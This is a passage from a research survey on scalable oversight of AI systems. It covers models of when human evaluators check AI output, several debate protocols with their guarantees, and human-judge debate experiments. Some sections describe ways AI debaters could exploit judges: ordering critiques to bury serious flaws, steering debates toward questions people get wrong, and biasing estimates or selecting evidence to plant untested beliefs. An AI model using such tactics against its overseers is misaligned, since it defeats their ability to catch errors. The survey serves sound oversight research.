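Limiting the length of answers reduces c. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an AI agent's work missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length. But a length limit can backfire if it removes evidence the checker needs. Suppose a short answer reduces c from 0.5 to 0.2 but also halves d to 0.3. At 95 percent accuracy, the benefit of checking is then 0.15, which is less than c, so the evaluator still accepts everything. A critique does better in the table because it reduces her effort without making errors harder to spot.

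Order matters whenever she may stop before the end. If she knows roughly how likely each claim is to be wrong, she should start where (1 − p)dV is largest compared with c. Usually she has to guess from what she has read so far. The critique of the tram report contained six quibbles, one mistaken objection and the bridge problem. She might start out thinking that any entry has an even chance of being serious, and lower this to one in three after one quibble, one in four after two, and so on. If a serious flaw is worth 10 and reading an entry takes effort worth 1.5, she will stop after five quibbles, when the expected benefit of the next entry falls to 1.4. She will therefore never reach the bridge problem if the six quibbles come first, though she would read about it straight away if it were at the top of the list. A protocol that lets the AI system choose the order thus gives the system a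 good deal of influence over the verdict.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can let through more errors or fewer. Take a report with ten claims, each 99 percent likely to be right. The chance of at least one error is 9.6 percent, so with the original values of d, V and c, the evaluator will check the report as a whole and miss errors in 3.8 percent of reports. Suppose the designer instead has her judge one claim at a time. Each check takes a tenth of the effort, or 0.05, plus 0.02 to work out what the claim refers to, for a total of 0.07. The expected benefit is 0.06, so she checks none of the claims and errors get through in 9.6 percent of reports. But if concentrating on a single claim raises her chance of spotting an error to 0.9, the benefit becomes 0.09. She then checks them all, and errors get through in about 1 percent of reports. A designer who splits up a question therefore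 needs to know both how much easier it makes errors to spot and how much effort it takes to start on each piece.

Paying evaluators more is a natural remedy, but its effect depends on what the developer pays for. Suppose an evaluator cares only about her pay and receives a bonus whenever the final answer is right. Checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus exceeds 16.7 points when the AI is 95 percent accurate, or 83 points when it is 99 percent accurate. The developer pays this bonus on nearly every answer, though most would have been right without her checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) addresses a problem of this kind in a model where workers choose how hard to look for AI errors. It builds on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that, under some payment schemes, the cost of sustaining people's effort rises rapidly as AI accuracy improves.

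If the developer instead pays only for caught errors, the bonus has to be just as large, but the expected payment stays at about half a point per answer at either level of accuracy. The developer then needs a way to tell which answers were wrong. Evaluators would also have a reason to report errors that aren't there, though the example assumes they don't.

Planted errors can get round the first problem. The developer adds answers known to be wrong, pays the evaluator for catching them and uses the results to estimate d. The plants also make errors more common. With the 95-percent system, if 4 of every 100 answers are plants, the overall error rate rises to 8.8 percent, just enough to make checking worthwhile. Missed errors then fall from 5 to 2 percent of the genuine answers. For this to work, the evaluator must be unable to recognise the plants and must gain as much from catching them as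 from catching real errors. The plants also take up some of the evaluator's time with answers that nobody needed judged.

A designer can also decide how long the evaluator should keep checking. After one clean check of an answer from the 90-percent system, the chance that it is wrong falls to 4.3 percent. A second check would bring a benefit of 0.26 but take effort worth 0.5, so the evaluator stops. If a check took effort worth only 0.2, she would stop after the second, and 1.6 percent of answers would have missed errors. With the developer's stakes of 100 per error, three checks would be worthwhile even at the original effort. These figures assume that each check has a fresh chance of finding the error. But a person who misread a contract once may well misread it again, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem for existing protocols how to combine pieces of evidence that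 share the same mistakes. Requiring a minimum number of rounds would then achieve less than the calculation suggests, unless each round brings in a different argument or a different person.

### What if she can check a little less?

The jump in the example comes partly from assuming that a check is all or nothing. But an evaluator can also skim, or spend two minutes on an answer instead of four. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models workers who adjust their checking time to the AI system's error rate and stop checking below a certain rate. Among workers who know the error rate and are still checking, the model predicts that better AI reduces only the time spent checking, not the number of errors they miss.

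Suppose, for example, that each minute of checking removes half of the remaining errors, a caught error is worth 10 and a minute of the evaluator's time is worth 0.1. She stops when 2 percent of answers are still wrong, because the errors she would catch in another minute are worth no more than the minute. If the system starts with a 16 percent error rate, she checks for three minutes; at 8 percent she checks for two, and at 4 percent for one, leaving 2 percent of answers wrong in each case. Improving the system reduces the errors that get through only once its own error rate is below 2 percent and she no longer checks.

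Making errors easier to find, by contrast, can save the evaluator time and also reduce the number of errors she misses. If each minute of checking removes three quarters of the errors, two minutes reduce the error rate from 16 to 1 percent. *Counting the Bandages* predicts the same pattern when AI output comes with sources or tests that make it easier to verify. This gives developers a reason to work on making answers easier to check as well as more accurate.

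The two models make different predictions about how a better AI system affects oversight. With fixed checks, more errors can get through, while with adjustable checks the number of errors that get through stays the same until the evaluator stops checking. Real tasks probably include both kinds of check. An evaluator can skim a passenger forecast, but has to find the relevant clause to learn whether a works contract covers one span of a bridge. *Counting the Bandages* tests two predictions, one about checking time and one about excessive trust, but its reviewers were AI systems, so it can't show how people adjust.

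### Handing over the work

Unlike an evaluator, who only decides whether to check, a worker with an AI assistant also decides whether to use it, and her employer sees only the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows how accurate she and the AI are and chooses how much work to delegate and how hard to check it. Checking harder catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less and is more tiring than the last. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

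Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best policy is always to do the work by hand, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. A tiny change in her ability to spot errors can move her from one policy to another. They suggest that this could explain why accountability sometimes breaks down suddenly in workplaces that use AI. The abruptness depends on the assumption that her payoff changes in direct proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, which gives her no reason to delegate only some of them. When they added a penalty that grows with the square of that share, workers delegated part of the work and the transition became smoother.

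A better AI system can leave an employer worse off, as the paper's default numbers show. A worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure. She succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI system succeeds 65 percent of the time with no effort on her part. Suppose that doing the task takes her effort worth 2 points and that she can't spot the system's errors. She averages 2.5 points by hand and 3.1 by delegating, so she delegates. Her employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30 percent of the effort, so the employer's average payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9. If the system succeeded only 55 percent of the time, delegating would average her 1.7 points, so she would do the work herself and the employer would keep the 6.9. Once she delegates, the employer doesn't get back to 6.9 until the system succeeds about 73 percent of the time.

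Being better at checking usually helps, but it can do harm if it leads a worker to delegate before she can catch enough errors to make up for it. Huang and colleagues found that rewarding visible checking makes people check more and shrinks the range of cases in which AI makes results worse. Time limits and overestimating the AI system both push workers towards delegating or checking less. In oversight, the developer is in the employer's position, because it bears most of the harm from a missed error but doesn't do the checking.

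To show how to fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician diagnosing patients from chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. A case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 with AI, while the system alone got 14 right. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the system's errors. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test, which is wise because the estimate rests on one person and a one-case difference between the clinician's 15 correct cases with AI and the system's 14 alone.

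### Advice that stops people looking

Advice can also change what an evaluator looks for. Chen and colleagues showed that free advice can worsen decisions, using a model in which the evaluator knows how reliable the advice is and can buy any amount of further information.

In their example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat patients. Treatment gains 1 point for each of the 30 percent who are at low risk and 3 points for each of the 10 percent who are severely ill, but loses 3 points for each of the remaining 60 percent. Without AI, the doctor runs tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 points per patient, with effort equivalent to 0.244 points. An AI system then flags exactly the severely ill patients. The doctor treats them and neither tests nor treats the rest, since treatment would harm two thirds of that group. Decisions are now worth 0.300 points, a drop of 17.6 percent, because the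 doctor no longer finds any of the low-risk patients. The doctor is still better off because the effort saved on testing outweighs this loss.

In a second example, a triage nurse sorts cases into three urgent categories and a routine one. She earns 30 points for correctly sorting an urgent case and 5 for a routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine makes her spend some attention on recognising routine cases, and she gets worse at telling the urgent ones apart. The loss is small, about 0.6 percent. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions if people take in just enough of it to stop looking for themselves. They recommend that audits of AI tools record whether people still order tests and look things up, as well as what they decide.

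Their proof that advice can't worsen decisions when there are only two possible situations doesn't cover the checking example, even though the evaluator there only has to decide whether an answer is right or wrong. The proof applies only when she can gather any amount of information, and here she can either do one check of a fixed size or none. Suppose the AI system is right 91 percent of the time and checking takes effort worth 0.5. She checks everything and misses errors in 3.6 percent of answers. If the developer then adds accurate confidence labels, marking half of the answers as 95 percent reliable and the other half as 87 percent reliable, she accepts the first half unread, checks the second, and misses errors in 5.1 percent of answers. Whether accurate confidence labels help may therefore depend on whether she can do part of a check.

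### Limited attention and unknown error rates

So far each answer has been a separate decision, but a day's answers all draw on the same attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies this to AI coding agents, which often have to ask a person to approve risky actions. A guard program that refers five hundred actions a day to the reviewer can lead to worse results than one that refers five, because routine requests tire the reviewer out before the dangerous one arrives. The checking example gives the same result if c rises through the day. If c starts at 0.3 and increases by 0.001 with each request, a reviewer facing a 10 percent error rate will stop checking after 300 requests and approve the last 200 unread. The results in *Oversight Has a Capacity* also come from modelling, not from human reviewers, so a designer would still have to measure how quickly people tire.

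Anyone using one of these models also needs to know the AI system's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* notes that a worker can estimate it only from audited work, and recommends erring on the side of distrust. An evaluator who accepts everything gets no new evidence about how often the system is wrong. If a new version is less accurate, she will keep accepting its answers until a mistake is discovered some other way. A developer who wants her to respond to the real error rate must therefore ensure that some answers are still checked, even when each check looks like a waste of her time.

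## The case for guarantees that assume little about the evaluator

The models in the previous section depend on figures such as how much effort a check takes and how often it finds an error. If those figures are wrong, training may lead an AI system to exploit the difference between the modelled evaluator and the real one. Another group of researchers, mostly theoretical computer scientists, wants protocols that stay safe whatever causes people's mistakes, provided the mistakes are rare enough. They borrow their methods from complexity theory and cryptography, where a guarantee must hold against every possible opponent.

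### The human oracle

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, represents the evaluator as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions the evaluator might receive, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, asked whether a contract covers the whole of a bridge, people might say no 90 percent of the time and yes 10 percent. Theorists call H a human oracle because they can ask it questions and get answers without assuming anything about how it works.

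The other half of the set-up is a procedure, M, that consults H. For the tram report, M might pair every figure in the report with the matching figure in the surveys, ask a person whether each pair agrees, and approve the report if they all do. Running M in full would take far too long, so debate serves as a shortcut to the answer M would have given. The shortcut helps only if that answer is safe. Irving notes in a comment elsewhere that systematic human bias can spoil the full computation, however good the debate is.

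M can deal with random mistakes by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't remove systematic errors, which M can avoid only by asking different questions.

Theorists have a technical reason for treating the oracle as a black box. Some of the most powerful results about checking proofs apply only when the checker knows every step of the computation, and nobody can write down the steps of human judgment. A result relativises if it holds for any oracle. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), AISI's alignment team considers relativisation essential for an interactive proof to be relevant to AI safety.

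### A protocol that allows for wrong answers

Irving assumes that the human H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. The assumption doesn't specify which questions H gets wrong. If ε is 1 percent and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, H may be wrong about any 100 of them.

The protocol then works as follows:

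1. Alice, an AI debater, argues that a statement is true. Bob, a second AI debater, tries to defeat her argument.
2. Bob marks a set of questions on which he rejects the human answer. The marked questions can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the procedure consults H on a marked question, Bob replaces the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument still succeeds.

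With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives an ε-fraction of errors. Suppose the statement is false and only people's mistakes support it. Those mistakes affect at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can defeat the argument by marking those questions and giving the right answers, without the designer having to know where the mistakes are.

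The protection causes some true statements to be rejected, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose Alice argues that the old bridge can carry trams and offers 25 pieces of evidence, which people judge separately, with the majority deciding. If Bob can overwrite ten of those judgments, she wins when all 25 favour her, since 15 remain, but loses when 20 do, since only ten remain. A statement that every figure in a report is right is even easier to defeat, because Bob only has to overwrite one answer.

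Bob can't write out his set of marked questions, because it would need an entry for every question anyone could ask. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. During the debate, Cliff decides whether to reject a given question and is then reset so that his answers stay consistent. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many and takes no human time.

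But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to build him up gradually as the debate proceeds. Debaters of limited ability are also a problem, because they can only mark sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. If people's mistakes follow no pattern that Bob can learn, he can't cancel them.

### Which questions do people get right?

The limit on Bob is undefined until someone specifies μ. Irving describes two candidates: the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that reach people at the end of a debate, once the debaters have been trained to play well.

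People's error rate on everyday questions could be very different from their error rate on the questions that trained debaters steer towards. Suppose people misjudge 100 out of 10,000 everyday questions, or 1 percent. If debaters learn to steer half of their debates towards those 100, people will be wrong half the time, even though their error rate on everyday questions hasn't changed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, which is a reason to expect something like this. The debaters might also arrive at questions unlike anything people normally see.

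Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety. The failure depends on which distribution sets Bob's limit. If the designer uses the natural distribution, an ideal Bob can still cancel all 100 mistakes, but he may also be able to overwrite almost everything else. Questions about the strength of one old bridge are a tiny share of the questions people normally get, so all of them could fit within his 1 percent. Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on Irving's post, using an example from computer science, and concluded that Alice would have "a very tough time" proving anything she couldn't establish without the oracle.

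If the designer uses the induced distribution instead, Bob's limit is proportional to the debate, but the evidence that people are usually right came from other questions. In the example, Bob could overwrite 1 percent of the answers when half of them are wrong.

The induced distribution does have the advantage that developers can observe it. They could record what trained debaters ask and test people on those questions. But more training might change the questions, and the developers would then have to test people again.

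### How could anyone measure ε?

Dai also asked how anyone could find the right value of ε by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no answer key. A researcher needs only 300 random questions answered without a mistake to be about 95 percent confident that people's error rate is below 1 percent, but it is hard to know that they made no mistakes without a key to check against.

Irving gave two responses. For some questions, a team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which researchers can compare with the ordinary ones. This requires knowing μ, which he called hard. The comparison also finds only the mistakes that more effort and expertise would correct, so if experts share a misconception with everyone else, the estimate of ε will be too low.

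Irving's other answer was to set ε by what is practical. Developers would raise it until the protocol stopped making progress on the work they need, such as safety research, then lower it slightly. He said this "isn't amazing". It also measures something different from human error. If the protocol becomes useless above 1 percent and people are wrong 3 percent of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the procedure wouldn't reveal this.

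Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of error. He pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or under someone's influence, and that skill and task difficulty also matter. Some of these conditions cause mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can cause mistakes in a predictable direction. His argument is close to the case for modelling the evaluator.

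### How little does the judge have to read?

A separate line of theory concerns how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict on a yes-or-no problem. The count includes bits inspected in both the original input and the debate transcript, but not the transcript's full length, which can be enormous.

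The savings come from cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step, and the step's two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

The main theorem is:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

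f is a yes-or-no problem, n is the length of its input in bits, and DQC(f) is its debate query complexity. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, however long it takes. The "/poly" allows some fixed advice for each input length. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debates of manageable length can decide everything in PSPACE. The new theorem adds that the judge can decide all of these problems by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n.

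For a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20. No protocol can do much better when every bit of the input matters, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach only about 2^k positions in the input. Letting the judge choose at random reduces the number by at most about three bits.

A bit of transcript is very different from a human judgment, so reading 20 bits may take much longer than a few seconds. In the theorem, the judge checks whether a simple logical operation on two bits has the right result. In the tram debate, she has to decide whether the wording of a works contract covers one span of a bridge, which might take a minute or an hour. In terms of the checking model, debate query complexity counts the things she reads, but not the effort each one takes or her chance of spotting an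 error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of human value judgments on this count as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes mistakes. If she reads each of 23 bits correctly with probability 0.99, she gets all of them right only 79 percent of the time. The efficiency comes from making the whole verdict depend on one disputed step, whereas Irving's protocol accepts a claim only if it would still hold without some of its support. A protocol that has to withstand human error will therefore need more human judgments than the minimum.

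### Arguments that survive small errors

Two further protocols are attempts to define which arguments are sturdy enough. They grew out of a different weakness of recursive debate, which is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then says whether his previous estimate was too high or too low and chooses which subclaim to examine next. In the last round, a person judges the remaining question. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and the reward grows with the size of the errors.

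Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims that must all be true, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and still give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and she gains little by pursuing it. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point.

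This would let Bob defeat honest arguments too, by expressing a little doubt about everything. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρδ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires 99 subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 99.

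An honest estimator can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument is stable. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since some correct answers will fail because nobody can find a stable argument for them. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training settles into a pattern where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best response to it. Three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem's definition of stability and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

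*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last question.

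For example, if Alice says two thirds of the papers in a field support her and the majority don't, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would reverse the result, so the protocol doesn't let her rely on that argument.

With d rounds of splitting, the protocol exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. When ρ is 4 and d is 3, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of exposing the false answer at least once. If each split has 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

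Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Any checker that treats human judgment as a closed box must consult it roughly ρ^d times, counting consultations by an honest debater as well as by the judge. They conclude that further progress will require relaxing the closed-box assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help. One such assumption might be that we have a good model of the evaluator.

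Chen, Kalai and Xi's method needs only one AI system, provided that the result doesn't change when at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The system commits to a complete list of questions and answers, proves that its conclusion follows from them, and lets the checker test a random sample against real human judgment. The sample needs on the order of 1/ε questions. If ε is 1 percent, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding an error in a list where more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong, even if the list has a million entries.

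Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a task robust by rephrasing its questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Only rephrasing could avoid a systematic error, and only if the error depends on the wording.

These results assume that the human's answer at the last step is correct. That assumption matters when a protocol is guaranteed to expose a liar in only one debate in 64. If the judge makes a random mistake on one final question in 20, an honest Alice will lose 5 percent of her debates, about three times that rate. Putting each final question to five people would correct most of these random mistakes, but would multiply the human work by five. If the mistakes are systematic, Alice can win by predicting them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope future protocols will address systematic human error.

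### Choosing which true things to say

Even when a debate protocol always produces the right verdict, the debaters usually have more than one way to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so should win, but that debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can present only the true evidence that points towards poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause that nobody tested.

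They demonstrate the mathematical version in an earlier debate protocol, where a debater states a probability in each round and a cross-examiner can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The debater shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. If each shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but the information accumulates over many rounds. Similarly, a coin with a 51 percent chance of heads looks fair over 100 tosses, but its bias becomes noticeable over 10,000, when it produces about 100 extra heads against a typical random variation of 50.

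Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a steady bias, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as a single round can. In their analysis, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1 percent of the time. The check takes more work, because the verifier has to compare a whole window of estimates with human judgment.

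The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, which is different from how much a person would notice or believe. It therefore shows that the rules allow this kind of influence, but not that people would be influenced. A judge who is saving effort may be especially vulnerable, because once the evidence answers the question she was asked, she has little reason to look for what the debater left out. To find out how much this matters, we would need to study how people respond to selective evidence.

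### How much modelling does this avoid?

Irving wrote that defining the error assumption "couples cognitive science and theory". He wants assumptions about people that are plausible to begin with, that experiments can verify, and that lead to good protocols.

His approach doesn't require a designer to know which biases people have, why they have them, or which questions trigger them. Someone who blames overconfidence for a mistake that comes from fatigue can still use the protocol safely, as long as the total number of mistakes is within the limit.

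Writing the evaluator as H: X → ΔY still assumes that her answer depends only on the question. A judge who has already approved 300 routine requests would have to give each answer with the same probability as one who has just started. A theorist can avoid this by including her tiredness and the previous 300 requests in the description of the question, but would then need to know how often people in that state are wrong.

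In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a limit on the chance that a human verifier who can make mistakes will accept a false claim from a single AI system, whatever strategy the system uses. The verifier makes a series of checks on the claim, rejects it as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough passes. But the theorem takes as given how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly, so anyone applying it has to supply those figures.

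How often a reviewer wrongly faults correct entries can decide whether her review is useful. Suppose one entry in 20 is wrong in a long document, and she wants a 95 percent chance of catching an error. She has to check 59 random entries. If she wrongly faults one correct entry in 100, she will reject a flawless document 45 percent of the time. If she wrongly faults only one in 1,000, that falls to 6 percent.

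To work out which reviews are feasible, Zhang and colleagues model the evaluator's reliability as a function of her effort, her expertise and the mental load of each check, and they limit the number of rounds to reflect fatigue. They began with a guarantee against every possible AI strategy, but still needed a model of human effort to apply it. They ran their simulations entirely on language models, so reliability figures for people are still missing.

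A single measurement of ε may not stay accurate either. In the checking example from the previous section, missed errors rose from 3.3 to 8.3 percent of answers once the AI system was accurate enough for the evaluator to stop checking. A protocol designed for an ε of 5 percent would have handled her error rate before the AI system improved but failed afterwards. Anyone who relies on a fixed ε assumes that evaluators will put in the same effort even when the AI system changes.

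Irving's protocol needs only an upper limit, ε, on the evaluator's error rate, which is easier to get right than a prediction of what each evaluator will do. An effort model could help set this limit even if some of its predictions are wrong. A designer could use the model to find the conditions in which people are likely to stop checking, measure their error rate there, and set ε above the worst result.

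## The case for choosing protocols by testing them on people

Designers may not need a model of the evaluator or a limit on her errors. They can write several versions of a protocol, have people use each one on questions with known answers, and keep the version that produces the most correct verdicts. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and designers could similarly come to trust a protocol without knowing why it works. A trial also reflects everything that affects a verdict, including boredom, misreading and habits that nobody has thought to put in a model.

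Researchers have been running roughly this kind of test since 2022, in debate experiments with human judges. The early results were discouraging and the later ones are better, though it is not clear exactly why.

### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between the two answers. Each worker rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

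Quotations improved workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotations added, and 71.7 percent with both quotations and arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

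The time limit probably doesn't explain the result, because accuracy in a pilot was almost the same with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the main experiment, half of the workers who saw arguments submitted an answer within 57 seconds. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Workers also slightly favoured the longer argument, although length did not predict which answer was right.

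The two writers had argued independently, without answering each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75 percent sure, rather than 60 percent, wrong answers fell to about 13 percent with or without the debate.

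### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed several things at once. Judges saw the debate and any passages the debaters quoted, but not the rest of the story. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent evidence. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, and learned the right answer after every debate.

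 In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. After each round, the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was and chose whether to continue. Her score was:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90 percent sure of an answer scores −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong.

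Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. An average round of debate improved the judge's score by 0.09, more than the penalty of 0.05 per round, while a round of consultancy improved it by only 0.01. The average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by saying 50 percent at the start and stopping there.

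The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations. It was also less persuasive as a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, fooling the judge 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants.

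Michael and colleagues reread the debates that judges got wrong. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 percent, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so that 25 percent is about six debates. The comparison with consultancy is also imperfect, because they introduced consultancy partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over time.

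### Seven trials before the main test

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) returned to AI debaters and found a clear advantage for debate. They used the same kind of story questions and again hid the story from the judges. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Software marked which quotations were genuine. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit. Every debate lasted three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues had seen judges stop too early.

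The researchers spent five weeks on seven smaller trials, changing the debaters, their instructions and the length of their arguments. They also trained 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. In the main test, which covered 47 questions and gave no feedback, judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. In a separate trial, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

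Testing a protocol can be more useful than relying on a plausible expectation of how it will work. For example, in some of Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge could question the debaters after each round, which should have let her direct them to whatever she was unsure about. To their surprise, this made no difference to accuracy.

They also compared 20 AI debaters of varying persuasiveness, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped its opponent. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate. A smaller test with human judges was consistent with the debate result, as accuracy fell when weaker models debated. Designers can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers, so if the pattern holds, they can improve debaters on questions that nobody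 can yet answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have preferences. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These 68 judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite scientific sources. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

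Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy changed it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, consultancy improved accuracy too, so the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Consultancy judges would have done better by always saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25.

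In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked scientific topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as supersonic flight and mirror-image molecules. They recruited about 690 participants and kept the responses of 507 across five conditions. About half of the 507 started with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic debate condition, each participant chose between two specific claims, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants had no source text or system for verifying quotations.

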